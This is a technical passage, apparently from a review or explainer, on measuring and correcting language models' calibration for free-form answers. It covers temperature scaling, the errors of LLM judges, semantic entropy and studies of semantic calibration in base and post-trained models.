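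In 2025, Luo and colleagues could run GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in this way through their online interfaces. Each provider decides whether to return token probabilities and can change the policy with a new model, so GPT-4o's successors may not return them. If a model returns none, we can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this works poorly for the most overconfident models. If all 50 samples are B, the other letters have an estimated probability of zero, which no temperature can change.

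## Why the tools fail on free-form answers

On multiple-choice questions, recalibration needs only the probabilities of a few letters and an answer key. These also supply the confidence and the right-or-wrong verdict that ECE requires for each prediction. When a model answers in its own words, it assigns probabilities to texts rather than answers, and someone has to decide whether each text is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard the problem of defining confidence and correctness for open-ended text as unsolved. Correctness is easier to judge on some tasks, because unit tests can check code and a program can check the final answer to a maths problem.

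### One answer, many texts

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.35, "It's Paris" with 0.30, "The capital is Paris" with 0.20 and "Lyon" with 0.15. Its probability for the answer Paris is 0.85, but its most probable text has a probability of only 0.35. If the model splits its probability like this on every question and its leading answer is right 85% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated about meanings. Yet ECE computed from the most probable text is 0.50, and the model appears badly underconfident. Lowering the temperature until that text has a probability of 0.85 would push the probability of Paris to almost 1, making the model overconfident.

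Wordings also compete for probability when a question lists its options, but free text has no such short list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible texts of 20 tokens, so we can't find every wording of an answer and add up the probabilities. Researchers usually sample answers and group those that mean the same. In an example from *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026), the question is whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" should count as one answer, and "Jessica" as another.

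### Long answers have low probabilities

If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token answer has a probability of about 0.12 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. These are the correct probabilities of the model writing exactly those words, but they are useless as confidences because nearly every long answer would fall into the lowest bin, however accurate the model was.

Length normalisation, here taking the 20th or 100th root, gives both answers a score of 0.9. This score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of any event. Suppose a model can write only two texts, "Paris" and "It is certainly Paris", each with a probability of 0.5. If the first is one token and the second is four, their normalised scores are 0.5 and 0.5^(1/4) = 0.84. These add up to 1.34, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1.

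Normalisation can also hide a model's uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence that gives the year of a battle. The year is a single token with probability 0.4, and the other nine have probabilities close to 1. The sentence scores about 0.4^(1/10) = 0.91, while the year by itself would score 0.40, even though the model is no surer of the year in the sentence.

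Such a score may still rank answers well. With enough labelled answers, Platt scaling or isotonic regression could turn it into a calibrated confidence. But a correction fitted to one-word answers would probably not work for full sentences, because the same doubt about a fact produces a different score in each format.

### How temperature can change the answer

Temperature scaling can't change a classifier's answer. Applied to whole texts, it keeps the texts in order, but the order of the answers can change. Suppose the right answer has one wording with a probability of 0.40, and a wrong answer has three wordings with 0.20 each:

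| Temperature | Right answer, one wording | Wrong answer, three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The wrong answer has the highest probability at T = 1, but the right one does at T = 0.5, so accuracy depends on the temperature. Raising T is the usual fix for overconfidence, but raising it to 2 here makes the model more confident in its wrong answer.

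The cause is the number of wordings. If an answer has a total probability of p, split evenly between m wordings, its weight after scaling (before renormalising) is

p^(1/T) × m^(1 − 1/T)

The first factor is ordinary temperature scaling of the answer's probability. The second favours answers with many wordings when T is above 1 and answers with few when T is below 1. It works like a separate offset for each answer, so it can change which answer ranks first.

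Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that this can happen with real models. They drew eight solutions per problem from three small models on maths, physics and coding benchmarks, and chose the answer with the most support. They then chose again after weighting the solutions to imitate a temperature of 0.25 over whole texts. The weighting lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B did worst, falling from 34.1% to 15.7% on olympiad-style maths problems, below the 21.5% it got from a single solution.

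Their explanation is the table's example with the right and wrong answers swapped. Several moderately probable solutions lead to the right answer, but the single most probable solution leads to a wrong one, and a low temperature favours that solution. In one setting, the typical total probability of correct solutions rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the right answer's lead over the most probable wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072, because the wrong answer's probability rose more.

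A temperature of 0.25 is a severe test for long solutions. When two solutions differ by 1 in log-probability, the weighting multiplies the odds between them by about 20, so a single solution can easily outweigh the other seven combined. Yang and colleagues also point out that the same temperature affects some problems far more than others. At T = 0.5, a log-probability difference of 0.5 between two texts multiplies the odds between them by 1.6, while a difference of 10 multiplies the odds by 22,000. One temperature is therefore unlikely to suit both short and long answers.

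### Tempering tokens and tempering whole texts

The calculations above apply the temperature to whole texts, but text generators apply it to each token in turn. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a model can write three texts, x1, x2 and y, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. It first chooses between x and y, and after x it chooses 1 or 2 with equal probability.

| | x1 | x2 | y |
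|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| T = 0.5 on whole texts | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| T = 0.5 on each token | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

If we square the probabilities of the three whole texts and divide by the sum of the squares, y's lead grows. If we instead temper each token, the first choice is between x with probability 0.6 and y with 0.4. Squaring and renormalising raises x to 0.69 and lowers y to 0.31. The texts x1 and x2 split the 0.69 equally, so each gets about 0.35, and y goes from the most probable text to the least probable. Tempering each token can therefore change the order of the texts.

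*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that whole-text tempering and token tempering agree only in degenerate cases. Whole-text tempering divides every text's weight by the same constant, while token tempering divides at each step by a constant that depends on the text so far. In the example, these constants multiply to 0.26 for x1 and x2 but to 0.52 for y, which doubles the weight of x1 and x2 relative to y. Karan and Du (2025) explain in *Reasoning with Sampling* that, at low temperatures, tempering each token favours tokens with several moderately likely continuations, while tempering whole texts favours tokens with a few very likely ones.

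The two methods also differ at high temperatures. As T grows, whole-text tempering moves the probability of each of the three texts towards a third, but token tempering moves that of y towards a half and those of the other two towards a quarter each. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih and colleagues (2023) call the token version "myopic". Exact whole-text tempering is impractical because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible text, so they fine-tune a model to approximate it.

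Raising the token temperature can make text less varied. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with two tokens, where the first is 1 with a probability of 0.51. The second token is almost a coin toss after a 1 and almost certain after a 0. A higher temperature makes the first token less likely to be 1, so the second token is less often close to a coin toss. With their probabilities, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the whole text slightly, from 1.08 to 1.05.

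A fitted token temperature can still help. Lamb and colleagues fitted a temperature for three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using next-token loss on a calibration set. They then drew ten short answers per question and grouped them by meaning. The fitted temperature generally gave better calibration and discrimination than fixed temperatures of 0.5 or 1. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia questions, one measure based on how widely the sampled meanings varied had an AUROC of 0.85 at the fitted temperature, up from 0.77 at T = 1.

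The fit has no direct link to meanings, so this success is empirical and not guaranteed. It also comes from short answers, where differences in wording and length build up less. Lamb and colleagues also graded fairly generously, taking up to four texts from the leading group and counting the answer as right if any matched the reference.

### Verdicts from fallible judges

Even a good confidence score has to be compared with a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The simplest method, exact match, accepts an answer only if it matches a listed reference answer. Another method measures how many words the answer and the reference share. If the reference is "Paris" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches. Its F1 score, which combines these two proportions (1 and 1/6), is 0.29. Several studies of language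 models' uncertainty required a score of at least 0.5 on a similar measure, ROUGE-L, so they would have marked this answer wrong.

Exact match can be far too strict. In a pilot study in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), it rejected 48 of the 115 answers that people judged correct, though it accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A language model acting as judge usually does better. In a later test on 384 answers from five question-answering systems, three such judges had an average error of 0.16 to 0.20 on right answers and 0.03 to 0.07 on wrong ones. The judges saw only the reference answers, which are often incomplete or out of date. About 30% of the answers that the dataset's labels marked wrong were factually correct.

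Other tasks give similar figures. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had people check a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Its counts imply that the judge rejected 15% of the right answers and accepted 3% of the wrong ones. Judges can also be too lenient. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's most common error was accepting something that people rejected. The judge agreed with two human reviewers on 89.5% and 87.0% of 200 items, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%.

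If a model's true accuracy is a, its measured accuracy is on average

a × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − a) × false-accept rate

A judge's miss rate is the share of right answers it rejects, and its false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the bias with a miss rate of 0.1 and a false-accept rate of 0.3. A judge with these rates overstates accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when above.

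The next table applies the formula to a perfectly calibrated model, assuming that a judge's error rates are the same at every confidence level. The error rates for the binary judge, which gives only right-or-wrong verdicts, are averages over two runs.

| Source of verdicts | Miss rate | False-accept rate | Measured accuracy at confidence 0.3 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, Feng and colleagues' pilot | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
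| Binary judge, Feng and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Legal judge, *Beyond Case Law* | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Illustration by Lee and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

With exact match, a calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 would have a measured ECE of 0.38. With the legal judge, its measured ECE would still be 0.13. Judge errors can also hide overconfidence. If a model has a confidence of 0.66 and is right 60% of the time, the judge in the last row would make it look perfectly calibrated.

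When we know both error rates, we can reverse the formula:

a = (measured accuracy − false-accept rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-accept rate)

For the last row at 0.9, this gives (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.90. Estimating the judge's error rates requires answers labelled by people. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 required about 200 labelled answers, even if the judge could score unlimited answers. Dividing by 0.60 also magnifies chance variation by a factor of 1.7. Correcting a whole reliability diagram is harder than correcting one accuracy, because the judge's error rates may differ between bins.

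### Errors that favour one confidence measure

Random mistakes by a judge make confidence measures harder to compare, but they affect every measure in the same way. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the effect on AUROC. If we flip 10% of the verdicts at random in a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.74 and one of 0.70 falls to 0.66, so their order stays the same.

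Systematic mistakes in deciding correctness can change how uncertainty measures rank, and answer length is a common source of them. Long answers get both lower text probability and lower word-overlap scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that this shared bias makes text probability look better at spotting errors than it is. They compared eight uncertainty measures under seven ways of deciding correctness. Answer length alone was a competitive measure when overlap or text similarity decided correctness, but it came last when language models were the judges. On 450 answers, the language models also agreed with people better than the overlap and similarity scores did, so the good results for length were probably an artefact.

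The choice of how to decide whether an answer is correct leaves room for cherry-picking. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested one simple measure that uses the probability of an answer's least likely token. It ranked in the top three on 12.5% of their datasets when they averaged over several judges, and on 50% when they chose the most favourable way of deciding correctness for each dataset. They recommend averaging over several judges, and found that using four roughly halved the variation in a measure's estimated performance.

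Wrong verdicts can also lead us to choose a harmful correction. In the pilot by Feng and colleagues, two models answered questions and stated how likely their answers were to be right. Using exact match to judge the answers, the researchers fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression, then chose whichever had the lowest Brier score among these two, the raw confidence and a constant. On new answers, the chosen rules' Brier score was 0.239 better than that of the raw confidence when judged by exact match, but 0.103 worse when judged by humans. With a threshold of 0.8 for accepting an answer, the chosen rules accepted 57 fewer right answers per 100 and rejected only 8 more wrong ones.

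For example, one correct answer in the pilot had a raw confidence of 1.00, which isotonic regression lowered to 0.72. Judged by the true verdict, the raw confidence is better, with a squared error of 0 against 0.08. But exact match marked the answer wrong, which changes the errors to 1 and 0.52 and makes the lower confidence look better. Every right answer that exact match rejects favors lower confidence in this way, so these grading errors add up instead of cancelling. The effect was smaller in a repeat on 255 new questions, where the chosen rule was worse by only 0.017, a difference that could be due to chance.

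Judges that can check facts help when reference answers are incomplete. Feng and colleagues built one that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and otherwise consults a note drawn from Wikipedia. The note depends only on the question, so a persuasive wrong answer can't influence which evidence the judge sees. The judge's average error was 0.08 on right answers, about half that of the best ordinary judge, and 0.07 on wrong answers. Feng and colleagues also warn against dropping answers that a judge declines to score. In their earlier tests, 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so leaving them out would lower measured accuracy.

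Human verdicts are a better standard but still imperfect. Two annotators working for Feng and colleagues looked up the facts and still disagreed on 44 of 400 short answers. When a longer answer mixes true and false claims, a single verdict for the whole text makes little sense.

### When many answers are valid

Some questions have no single right answer, so even a perfect judge can't determine what the probabilities should be. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates calibration to correctness from calibration to a target distribution. Calibration to correctness means that confidence in a factual claim should match how often such claims are true. Calibration to a target distribution means that the model's outputs should follow the requested distribution when a prompt asks for random draws, and reflect the range of valid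 answers when a question has many.

Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Suppose its probability for "7" is 0.6. Every number in the range is a valid reply, so a judge would always mark "7" right, and top-answer ECE would treat the model as underconfident by 40 points. But a random choice should give "7" a probability of 0.1, so 0.6 is 50 points too high. Fitting the temperature to the judge's verdicts would push the probability of "7" towards 1, while lowering it to 0.1 requires a higher temperature.

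A prompt asking for a random number specifies the target distribution, but for "What book should I read next?" someone has to choose it. The target could reflect what readers in general enjoy, what critics recommend or what suits this particular reader, and a model that matches one of these may not match the others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing outputs with a reference distribution is only as reliable as the definition of that distribution. They also cite evidence that each stage of post-training makes outputs less varied. A correctness score wouldn't detect this loss of variety, because a model that recommends the same good book to everyone gives a valid answer every time.

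Which kind of calibration to use therefore depends on the task. A model that simulates survey respondents should reproduce the spread of their opinions, even though no single reply is right or wrong. A model that answers medical questions should have confidence that matches its accuracy. Someone asking for a book recommendation might want both varied suggestions and a reliable estimate of how likely they are to enjoy each one. The model's probability of writing a title can't provide both. If 50 books would suit the reader equally well, varied suggestions require a probability of about 0.02 for each title, but the model's confidence that the reader will like each one should be close to 1.

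## Grouping free-form answers by meaning

A free-form question has no list of options, but we can build one from the model's answers. We ask the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and treat each group as an option. The largest group gives the model's answer, and the confidence is that group's share of all the answers. Suppose 35 of 50 answers to a question about the capital of France mean "Paris", 10 mean "Lyon" and 5 mean "Marseille". The model's answer is then Paris, with a confidence of 0.70.

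Each question now has one confidence score and, once someone has judged whether the leading answer is right, one correctness label. We can then compute ECE as for a classifier. A model is semantically calibrated if its leading answer is right 70% of the time on questions where the largest group has 70% of the samples, and likewise for other percentages.

The share estimates a sum that nobody could compute directly:

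P(class k) = sum of p(text) over every text that means k

Each sampled answer counts once, whatever its length, so long answers no longer get tiny confidences. Different wordings of the answer "Paris" count toward the same confidence instead of splitting it.

Each group's share of the samples estimates the model's probability for that meaning only if we sample at a temperature of 1. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the first one's expected share to 0.84. The largest share also tends to be too high when there are few samples, because we choose the largest group after counting. If two answers are equally likely, the larger group has an average share of 0.62 with 10 samples and 0.56 with 50.

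The confidence also applies to the leading answer, which may not be the one a user sees. In the example, a chatbot that samples a single reply would answer "Lyon" a fifth of the time, and the right confidence for that reply is 0.20.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced such groups in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed them in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, using a smaller model trained to recognise implication to check this. Semantic entropy is the entropy calculated from each group's share of the answers. It is 0.80 for the Paris example, zero if all 50 answers mean the same, and 3.91 if all 50 differ in meaning.

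Both papers used semantic entropy for discrimination, which means separating right answers from wrong ones. Lamb and colleagues point out that neither tested calibration. We can know that an answer with an entropy of 0.80 is more doubtful than most without knowing how often such answers are wrong.

The group shares can also reflect the probabilities of the answers. Kuhn and colleagues added up the length-normalised probabilities of the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues also used plain counts, which work for models that return no probabilities.

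### When the groups are wrong

Grouping errors change the confidence. If the grouping splits the 35 Paris answers into groups of 25 and 10, confidence drops from 0.70 to 0.50, and a calibrated model looks underconfident. Merging answers with different meanings raises confidence and makes a calibrated model look overconfident.

Lamb and colleagues found that models trained to recognise implication often fail to match "20" with "twenty", and may treat two nearby dates as the same, so they converted numbers and dates to a standard format before grouping. To check the result, they took 100 questions with ten answers each, had Claude 4.5 assess the groups, and reviewed its judgments by hand. The grouping was right 94% of the time. Most errors put equivalent refusals, such as different ways of saying "I am not sure", in separate groups. If six of ten samples are refusals, each in its own group,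 and the other four give the same guess, that guess becomes the model's answer.

Comparing every pair of answers takes 45 comparisons for 10 samples and 1,225 for 50. Nakkiran and colleagues first reduced each answer to a short standard form, usually with a language model. For most maths answers, they could extract the final result with a simple program and compare it directly. For trivia, they then used a language model to check whether short forms such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" meant the same thing.

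Imperfect judgments may also produce inconsistent groups. A judge might match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Wang and Holmes (2024) raise this problem in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, along with the deeper problem that equivalent meaning is not always the right test. Suppose a model is certain of an answer but supports it with a different fact each time. Few of the replies imply one another, so the model looks as uncertain as if its answers differed. Reducing replies to their core answer avoids this for factual questions, but a translation or a summary has no core answer to extract.

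Wang and Holmes replace groups with a score for how similar two texts are for a given task. For each candidate reply, they average its similarity to other samples from the model, then choose the candidate with the highest average, which is the model's expected score. If a model's translations have an expected score of 0.80 but an average similarity of 0.65 to the reference translations, the model is overconfident by 0.15. Binning the expected scores gives a version of ECE that doesn't require marking each answer right or wrong. It becomes ordinary ECE when the similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The result depends on the similarity measure, so two reasonable choices could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

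### Early evidence from ambiguous questions

Before there was a theory of semantic calibration, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* that how often a model repeats an answer is a useful measure of confidence. They tested PaLM, a large Google model, and Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. For each question, they took the model's answer at a temperature of zero and counted how many of ten samples matched it. Answers matched only if they were identical apart from capitals and punctuation, but a more sophisticated test of equivalence didn't help much.

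They were especially interested in questions with more than one reading. "Where is the World Cup going to be?" may ask for a country or for the cities that will host matches. The prompt encouraged the model to write out a reading of such questions before answering. If two readings are equally likely and the model is sure of a different answer to each, the leading answer has a share of about one half. The probability of either answer given its reading would be close to 1, which doesn't reflect the uncertainty about which reading was meant.

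| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, text probability | ECE, repetition | AUROC, text probability | AUROC, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, Natural Questions | 51.7% | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| PaLM, TriviaQA | 72.5% | 0.205 | 0.052 | 0.826 | 0.844 |
| PaLM, ambiguous questions | 44.8% | 0.316 | 0.120 | 0.731 | 0.821 |
| Flan-PaLM, Natural Questions | 65.8% | 0.098 | 0.137 | 0.833 | 0.797 |
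| Flan-PaLM, ambiguous questions | 57.6% | 0.356 | 0.137 | 0.698 | 0.794 |

Repetition helped most on ambiguous questions. Using it, Flan-PaLM could answer 52.9% of them with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 27.3% using text probability. Part of this advantage may arise because stating an interpretation of the question adds tokens, which lowers the probability of the text.

We can't tell from a low share whether the model is unsure what the question means or unsure of the answer. When Cole and colleagues tried to predict which questions were ambiguous, the best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering "ambiguous". They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which inflates the leading answer's share, so their ECEs don't measure how well calibrated PaLM's own probabilities were.

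### Why training on tokens could calibrate meanings

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and the loss has no term for meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that semantic calibration can appear anyway. They start with a collapsing function, which takes a question and a text and returns a class number. The function can group answers in any way, such as by first letter, and a model may be calibrated for one collapsing function but not for another. Semantic calibration is calibration for a function that groups answers by meaning.

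The first step extends the result that a classifier is calibrated exactly when no remapping of its probabilities would lower its loss. Suppose the leading group has a confidence of c on some set of questions and is right on a fraction a of them. We multiply the probability of every text in that group by e^t and renormalise. The average loss on the reference answers changes by

log(1 − c + c·e^t) − a·t

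At t = 0, the slope of this expression is c − a, so if the model is overconfident, a small negative t lowers the loss. If c = a, no value of t lowers it. With c = 0.70 and a = 0.60, the best t multiplies the probability of every Paris text by 0.64. This lowers the confidence to 0.60 and reduces the average loss per answer by 0.023.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, for any model, collapsing function and set of questions, the leading class is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. They call the second condition local loss optimality. They also proved an approximate version, in which a small calibration error corresponds to a small possible reduction in loss. The adjustment can depend only on the confidence, so opposite errors on history and law can still cancel at the same confidence.

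The second step is to assume, as with multiple-choice questions, that pretraining leaves no easily learned way to lower the loss. Researchers have proved this only for idealised training.

This adjustment may be hard to learn because a model only outputs probabilities for the next token, so it can't rescale whole texts directly. Suppose it begins with "Paris" half the time and "The" the other half, and after "The" it names Paris 40% of the time. Its confidence in Paris is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. To lower this to 0.60, it must reduce the probability of starting with "Paris" from 0.50 to 0.43 and the probability of naming Paris after "The" from 0.40 to 0.30. The right change to the first token depends on which answer is likely to follow each opening.

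Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small extra circuit can make these changes if the model has access, at each token, to the probability that its answer will fall in the leading class. This shows that the model could represent the adjustment, but not that training would produce it. The condition concerns only the model's own answers, so a model that would answer "Lyon" 70% of the time needs access to that probability whether or not Lyon is correct.

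This reasoning gives a prediction that we can check without knowing any correct answers. A base model should be semantically calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over the classes. The prediction applies only to the leading answer. Calibrating all the classes at once would require far more adjustments than a model could easily learn, so the argument doesn't imply that a runner-up with a 20% share is right 20% of the time.

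### Over 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems (the school-level GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which contains questions chosen because they were hard for GPT models). They took up to 10,000 questions from each set, put five solved examples in every prompt, and drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1.

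The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for maths only, chain-of-thought (step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer). The example sentences varied in structure so that the model would phrase the same answer in different ways. Some models, especially Qwen, wrote out their reasoning even when asked for just the answer to a maths problem, so the researchers discarded replies that were too long to be a bare answer.

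They ran over 650 evaluations and measured calibration with SmoothECE. Nearly all the base models, even those with less than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Larger models were not better calibrated than smaller ones, although they are on multiple-choice questions.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. The earlier comparison of supervised and DPO versions of Mistral 7B fits the theory too, but it covers only one line of models.

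They also tested the condition that a model can predict its own answers. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles, they trained a small LoRA adapter on GSM8K to output the final answer immediately, using the model's own sampled answers as targets. The remaining gap between the adapter's distribution and the model's measures how hard the model's answers are to predict. Models with a small gap were well calibrated.

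Most of the combinations with a large gap involved chain-of-thought, so some other effect of reasoning could explain much of this pattern. That explanation works less well for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, which had both a large gap and a large calibration error when it answered in sentences without reasoning.

### Correct but underconfident reasoning

Chain-of-thought made base models underconfident on both sets of maths problems. The same models were calibrated when they answered the problems immediately, so the problems were not the cause. Post-trained models using chain-of-thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder set.

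The underconfidence comes from voting. Suppose 30 of 50 reasoning attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach different wrong answers. The right answer wins easily, and would do so on almost every similar problem, so the leading answer's accuracy is close to 100% even though its confidence is only 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K, where the leading answer was almost always correct but often had only a weak plurality.

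The model could lower its loss by favouring the leading answer, but it would have to do so from the first token of its reasoning, when it usually can't predict which answer it will reach. Reasoning improves accuracy because it lets the model work out things it couldn't have said immediately, and for the same reason the argument for calibration no longer applies.

If the leading answer is always right and has 60% of the samples, a single attempt chosen at random is right 60% of the time. A confidence of 0.60 is then good for one attempt but too low for the result of the vote.

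With labelled problems, we could correct the vote by applying temperature scaling to the shares themselves. If the right answer has a share of 0.60 and four rivals have 0.10 each, a temperature of 0.5 raises the right answer's share to 0.90. The groups stay in order, so the answer can't change. We still couldn't correct the shares for a question on which all 50 samples agree.

### One temperature for short answers

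Lamb and colleagues applied the temperature to the tokens instead, and sampled new answers at the fitted value. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer. They compared a single temperature with two more flexible corrections. Vector scaling uses a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, and adaptive temperature scaling predicts a temperature for each token in context.

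The table gives ECE with equal-count bins, using each group's plain share of ten samples as the confidence. The two fixed settings have the paper's labels.

| Model and questions | Fixed, labelled T = 1 | Fixed, labelled T = 0.5 | Fitted T | ECE at fitted T | Vector scaling | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 1.26 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 1.80 | 0.080 | 0.170 | 0.204 |
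| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 1.18 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.152 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 2.00 | 0.057 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 2.41 | 0.155 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| Ministral, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 1.70 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 1.38 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 1.75 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
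| Ministral, SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.081 | 1.09 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.112 |

The labels for the two fixed temperatures, T = 0.5 and T = 1, are probably swapped. Ministral's fitted temperature on TriviaQA is 1.18, so its ECE at that temperature, 0.064, should be close to its ECE at T = 1. Instead, it is close to the 0.062 labelled T = 0.5 and far from the 0.175 labelled T = 1. Halving the temperature is also unlikely to improve calibration when the best temperature is above 1. If the labels are swapped, Qwen's AUROC for semantic entropy on TriviaQA was 0.83 at T = 1, not 0.77, and the fitted temperature raised it only to 0.85.

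Averaged over the six results on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the fitted temperature still gave the lowest ECE, at 0.077, compared with 0.144 for the better fixed setting, 0.159 for vector scaling and 0.174 for adaptive scaling. On SQuAD, where the models answered about 95% of the questions correctly and were already well calibrated, the fitted temperature slightly worsened ECE but generally improved AUROC.

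Lamb and colleagues attribute the success of a single temperature to its simplicity. They argue that a method that adjusts every token separately can reduce its training loss by fitting filler words, which have no bearing on the answer. This is plausible, but the comparison may be unfair to the flexible methods, because Lamb and colleagues trained them at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the single temperature and didn't try other rates. Vector scaling often ended up close to the better fixed setting, which may mean its multipliers barely moved.

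Applying a temperature to tokens carried less of its usual risk here because the prompts contained four or ten examples of brief answers. When an answer is a single token, this is the same as applying the temperature to a classifier's labels.

The researchers fitted temperatures with more than one version of the next-token loss, then kept the temperature whose confidence had the lowest Brier score on 2,000 other questions. The final choice therefore depended on meaning and correctness as well as next-token loss. The method also needed a new temperature for each dataset, since Llama's best value was 1.26 on TriviaQA but 2.00 on Natural Questions.

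Lamb and colleagues use "base" for instruction-tuned models before correction, so their conclusion that base models are poorly calibrated doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues. With plain group shares as the confidence, the fitted temperatures were all above 1, which suggests that these models were too confident in their tokens, as many post-trained models were in the larger study. The evidence is weakest for Ministral on TriviaQA, where five of the paper's seven confidence measures led to a temperature of exactly 1. A base model in the usual sense, if already calibrated, should have a best temperature close to 1 and gain little from scaling.

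For Llama on Natural Questions, calibration improved as the number of sampled answers rose from 5 to 25, though most of the gain came by about 10. Part of this gain is expected from counting alone, because the largest group's share is inflated most when there are few samples.

Another change by Lamb and colleagues was to grade the answer from the largest group, whereas earlier work graded a separate answer generated at a low temperature. The semantic entropy is then computed from the same samples that produced the answer. With the fitted temperature and plain counts, this change raised Qwen's AUROC on SQuAD from 0.71 to 0.78.

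### Calibration on new questions

A temperature fitted to one dataset may not suit another, so Jin and colleagues tested whether changes to the model itself transfer better. They used CALM to further train four preference-trained models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and tested them on TriviaQA. They measured calibration with Sem-ECE, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues proposed in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026). Sem-ECE samples several answers, groups them by meaning and treats each group's share of the samples as the model's confidence in that answer.

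The table also includes the same models' top-answer ECE on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Multiple choice, uncorrected | Free-form, uncorrected | Free-form, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.142 | 0.111 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Average | 0.171 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

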